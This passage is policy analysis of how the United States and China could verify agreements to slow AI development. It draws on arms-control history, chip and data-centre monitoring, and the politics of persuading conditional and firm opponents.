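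In an invented example, *δ* is 0.9, which makes the disputed issues worth 10 over the long run. A conflict would leave the watching state with 5 and the watched state with 3, so *S* is 2. Successful arming would give the watched state 8, so *G* is 5. If cheating lowers the watched state's payoff by 0.1 and has a 20 per cent chance of success in each period, the watching state must be able to detect it at least 31 per cent of the time.

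If satellites and spies can do that, the two states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise the watched state has to let inspectors in. But inspectors also learn about defences, factories and other secrets that would help their own government in a conflict. If they learn too much, their government would do better to exploit the information than to keep the deal, so the watched state keeps them out. Coe and Vaynman call this limit on what inspectors can learn the security requirement. In the example, the deal fails if inspections raise the watching state's expected payoff from conflict above about 6.1.

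Faster cheating makes both requirements harder to meet. If the chance of success in each period rises from 20 to 30 per cent, the watching state must detect cheating at least 56 per cent of the time, and the limit on its payoff falls from 6.1 to 5.6. Rapid progress in AI could have this effect, because a country that secretly resumed training might pull ahead within months.

Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in several historical cases:

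- **Warships and armies.** Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count. They did not limit armies or aircraft, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how small its stocks of war material were.
- **Iraq.** In the 1990s Saddam Hussein's government obstructed inspections of his palaces, where inspectors could have learned how to get past his guards. American officials took this as evidence that he was hiding weapons.
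- **Intermediate-range missiles.** For the 1987 treaty, the United States devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type, without revealing the details of permitted ones.

A limit on the number of large data centres could work like the naval treaties, with satellites doing most of the monitoring. A limit on training would need the other state's cooperation because, as Harack and colleagues note, governments can't reliably tell from outside what another state's computers are doing. The same chips may serve a company's customers, an intelligence agency and an army, so an inspector might learn about all three.

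Better analysis could make monitoring more intrusive. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that a system that can detect forbidden training in a data centre's records could also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. The monitored government also has to consider what a rival might later learn by analysing stored records with more capable systems.

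Coe and Vaynman believe the trade-off also explains the domestic politics of arms control. In their view, hawks are hard to satisfy because the other side won't accept the inspections that would reassure them. This explanation fits part of the fight over SALT II, but not the defeat of the test ban, whose leading opponents worried mainly about American warheads.

The model also treats arming as a cost, whereas developing AI also brings profits and economic growth. A president who values those benefits more than the reduction in risk sees nothing to save by stopping, so *S* is zero or less and no monitoring can produce a deal. Daley likewise writes that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint where none exists.

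### How better tools could change minds

Conditional opponents are the most likely to change their minds. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident that the other is also holding back, and that a pact could provide that confidence without trust. AI companies face the same problem with one another. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing industry consensus that a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that no lab can risk going first. In 2025, JD Vance questioned whether others would join a pause. On-site measurement helped resolve a similar doubt about Soviet nuclear tests in 1990.

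Better tools could also weaken an argument that persuades undecided people. Baker and colleagues cite a report that technology lobbyists turned Congress away from regulation by warning that strict safety rules would give China the lead. If American inspectors could check China's compliance, that warning would be a weaker argument against a mutual limit. Lobbyists worried about profits would still oppose the limit, but fewer legislators might listen to them. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 27 per cent said the pace was about right.

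Less intrusive tools would make agreements easier to accept. Kimpson's sensor measures a chip's electric current and does not read its code. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if inspectors can't tell what a data centre is doing, they can fall back on shutting it down. If inspectors could reliably tell permitted work from forbidden work, companies could keep serving customers, which should reduce their opposition.

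Some companies might profit from verification. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could check how foreign buyers used its chips, it could replace some export bans with inspections, and American companies could sell more. Chip makers such as Nvidia would then have a commercial reason to support monitoring. Industry groups have so far lobbied against tracking chips, but the bill they opposed was meant to enforce export bans, not relax them.

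Even if verification technology doesn't persuade opponents, it can be useful when a crisis changes their minds. Baker and colleagues think an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near miss could push rivals to cooperate quickly, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. Past investment would then determine whether governments had tested equipment available or only designs. Satellites played a similar part in the Cold War. Coe and Vaynman argue that talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964 and succeeded in 1972 because satellites had made the limits easier to monitor. But the Soviet Union had also caught up in missile numbers by then, which made a freeze more attractive to Moscow.

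### Why better tools might change little

Firm opponents can turn to other objections, as the Heritage Foundation did when detection of nuclear tests improved. Even perfect monitoring of Chinese data centres would not address Trump's claim that the danger of AI is a hoax, or David Sacks's claim that companies want rules to hold back their rivals.

Other opponents may ask for proof that no one is cheating, which no inspector can give. They can already point to the million or so untraced chips, even if most of them are in ordinary use. Daley expects some demands for better detection to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements" and others to expose real defects. He recommends that both sides test the equipment together before they negotiate, so that critics can't raise a new technical doubt every time an agreement comes close. Scientists from many countries spent two decades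 doing this for the test ban, a pace that is probably far too slow for AI.

Even a very accurate monitor would give critics arguments to use. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If 10,000 chips each had a monitor with the same error rate, inspectors would face more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Engineers could probably reduce that number by combining readings from many chips. But a sceptic could still describe ignored alarms as missed violations, and the monitored country could describe every investigation as harassment.

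Detecting a violation also doesn't settle how to respond to it. Fred Iklé raised this problem for nuclear treaties in 1961, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave it out of their analysis. It may be more serious with AI, because a country can dismantle an illegal missile but can't easily take back a copied model. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, a rapid process for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties agreed in advance. A senator who doubts that any president would impose those penalties would have no reason to change position because of better sensors.

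These problems can make each other worse. In Daley's account, fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, which leaves more uncertainty about its compliance. Opponents in the other country cite that uncertainty to demand a stricter standard, which requires more intrusive monitoring and increases the fear of spying. Better technology breaks this cycle only if it reveals less about matters unrelated to compliance, as the missile sensor did. Daley proposes equipment whose output the inspected government can audit. Researchers have reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley considers the approach unproven against a hostile state.

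### Who has to agree

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) assumes "substantial political will" for cooperation before assessing any tools. That is reasonable for a technical survey, but it leaves out the people better tools would have to persuade.

Supporters of an AI agreement may have fewer opponents to win over than treaty supporters did in 1979 or 1999, because the agreement doesn't have to be a treaty, which 34 senators can block. The American and Chinese presidents announced their understandings of September and November 2026 without a Senate vote. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, similarly proposed a joint statement by Trump and Xi on slowing the most advanced AI development.

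The opponent who matters most may therefore be the president. A conditional opponent in the White House could accept a limit once the monitoring was good enough, even if 34 senators still objected, while a firm opponent could refuse one that most senators wanted. An agreement that rests on one person's judgement is also easier to abandon. In 1986 Reagan dropped the SALT II limits, which the Senate had never approved. Xi would also have to agree, and Congress would still matter because it controls research money and might have to pass a law to let foreign inspectors into private data centres.

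Trump has accepted some outside checks at home. The White House announced in December that AI laboratories would hire external safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). This gives American officials and companies some practice with independent monitoring, but it does not commit the United States or China to a limit or give Beijing any information about American compliance.

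### How to tell conditional opponents from firm ones

People who oppose limits only because they doubt verification should behave differently from those with other reasons.

| Test | Conditional opponent | Firm opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Money for verification research | Supports it, even if it could make a limit on the United States possible | Opposes it, or supports only tools for watching China |
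| A standard that would be good enough | States one in advance and keeps to it | Avoids stating one, or raises it when the tools improve |
| Trials in American data centres | Accepts them if China does the same | Accepts inspections only abroad |
| Agreements the person likes | Asks how anyone will check them | Doesn't ask |
| A successful joint test | Drops or narrows the objection | Moves to a different objection |

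Support for research is the easiest behaviour to observe, and specific proposals already exist. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a dedicated US government project to develop verification methods, including a defence contract with Nvidia for monitoring hardware. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which AI company employees signed in July, asks for the tools to slow AI down but not for a slowdown, so someone undecided about a pause could support it. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Sam Altman has discussed building such tools with the White House so the government would have the option to use them.

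A senator's support for verification research is only modest evidence that they could be persuaded, because a firm opponent might back research to postpone a decision. A vote against the research is also ambiguous, since a senator may think the money would be wasted.

It would be easier to tell whether a senator's doubts were sincere if the senator stated what standard of verification would be enough. A senator might say, for example, that a limit on AI training would be acceptable if American monitors had a 90 per cent chance of finding a secret training run above 10²⁶ calculations within 30 days. Engineers could test equipment against that standard, and voters could see whether the senator supported the limit once the equipment met it.

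Supporting verification research is weaker evidence that an opponent is conditional than naming a standard and accepting a limit once the equipment meets it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an opponent is equally likely to be conditional or firm, and that 70 per cent of conditional opponents would support the research, against 35 per cent of firm ones. By Bayes' theorem, supporting it raises the probability that the opponent is conditional from 50 to 67 per cent. If half of conditional opponents would also name a standard and accept a limit once it was met, but only 5 per cent of firm ones would, doing both raises the probability to about 95 per cent. This calculation assumes the two actions are independent within each group, which exaggerates the effect if the same political pressure produced both.

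Even without new equipment, the understanding on military AI can be used to test whether opponents' objections are consistent. A politician who rejects limits on training because China might cheat should also worry that China might break this promise, unless they think that would do the United States little harm.
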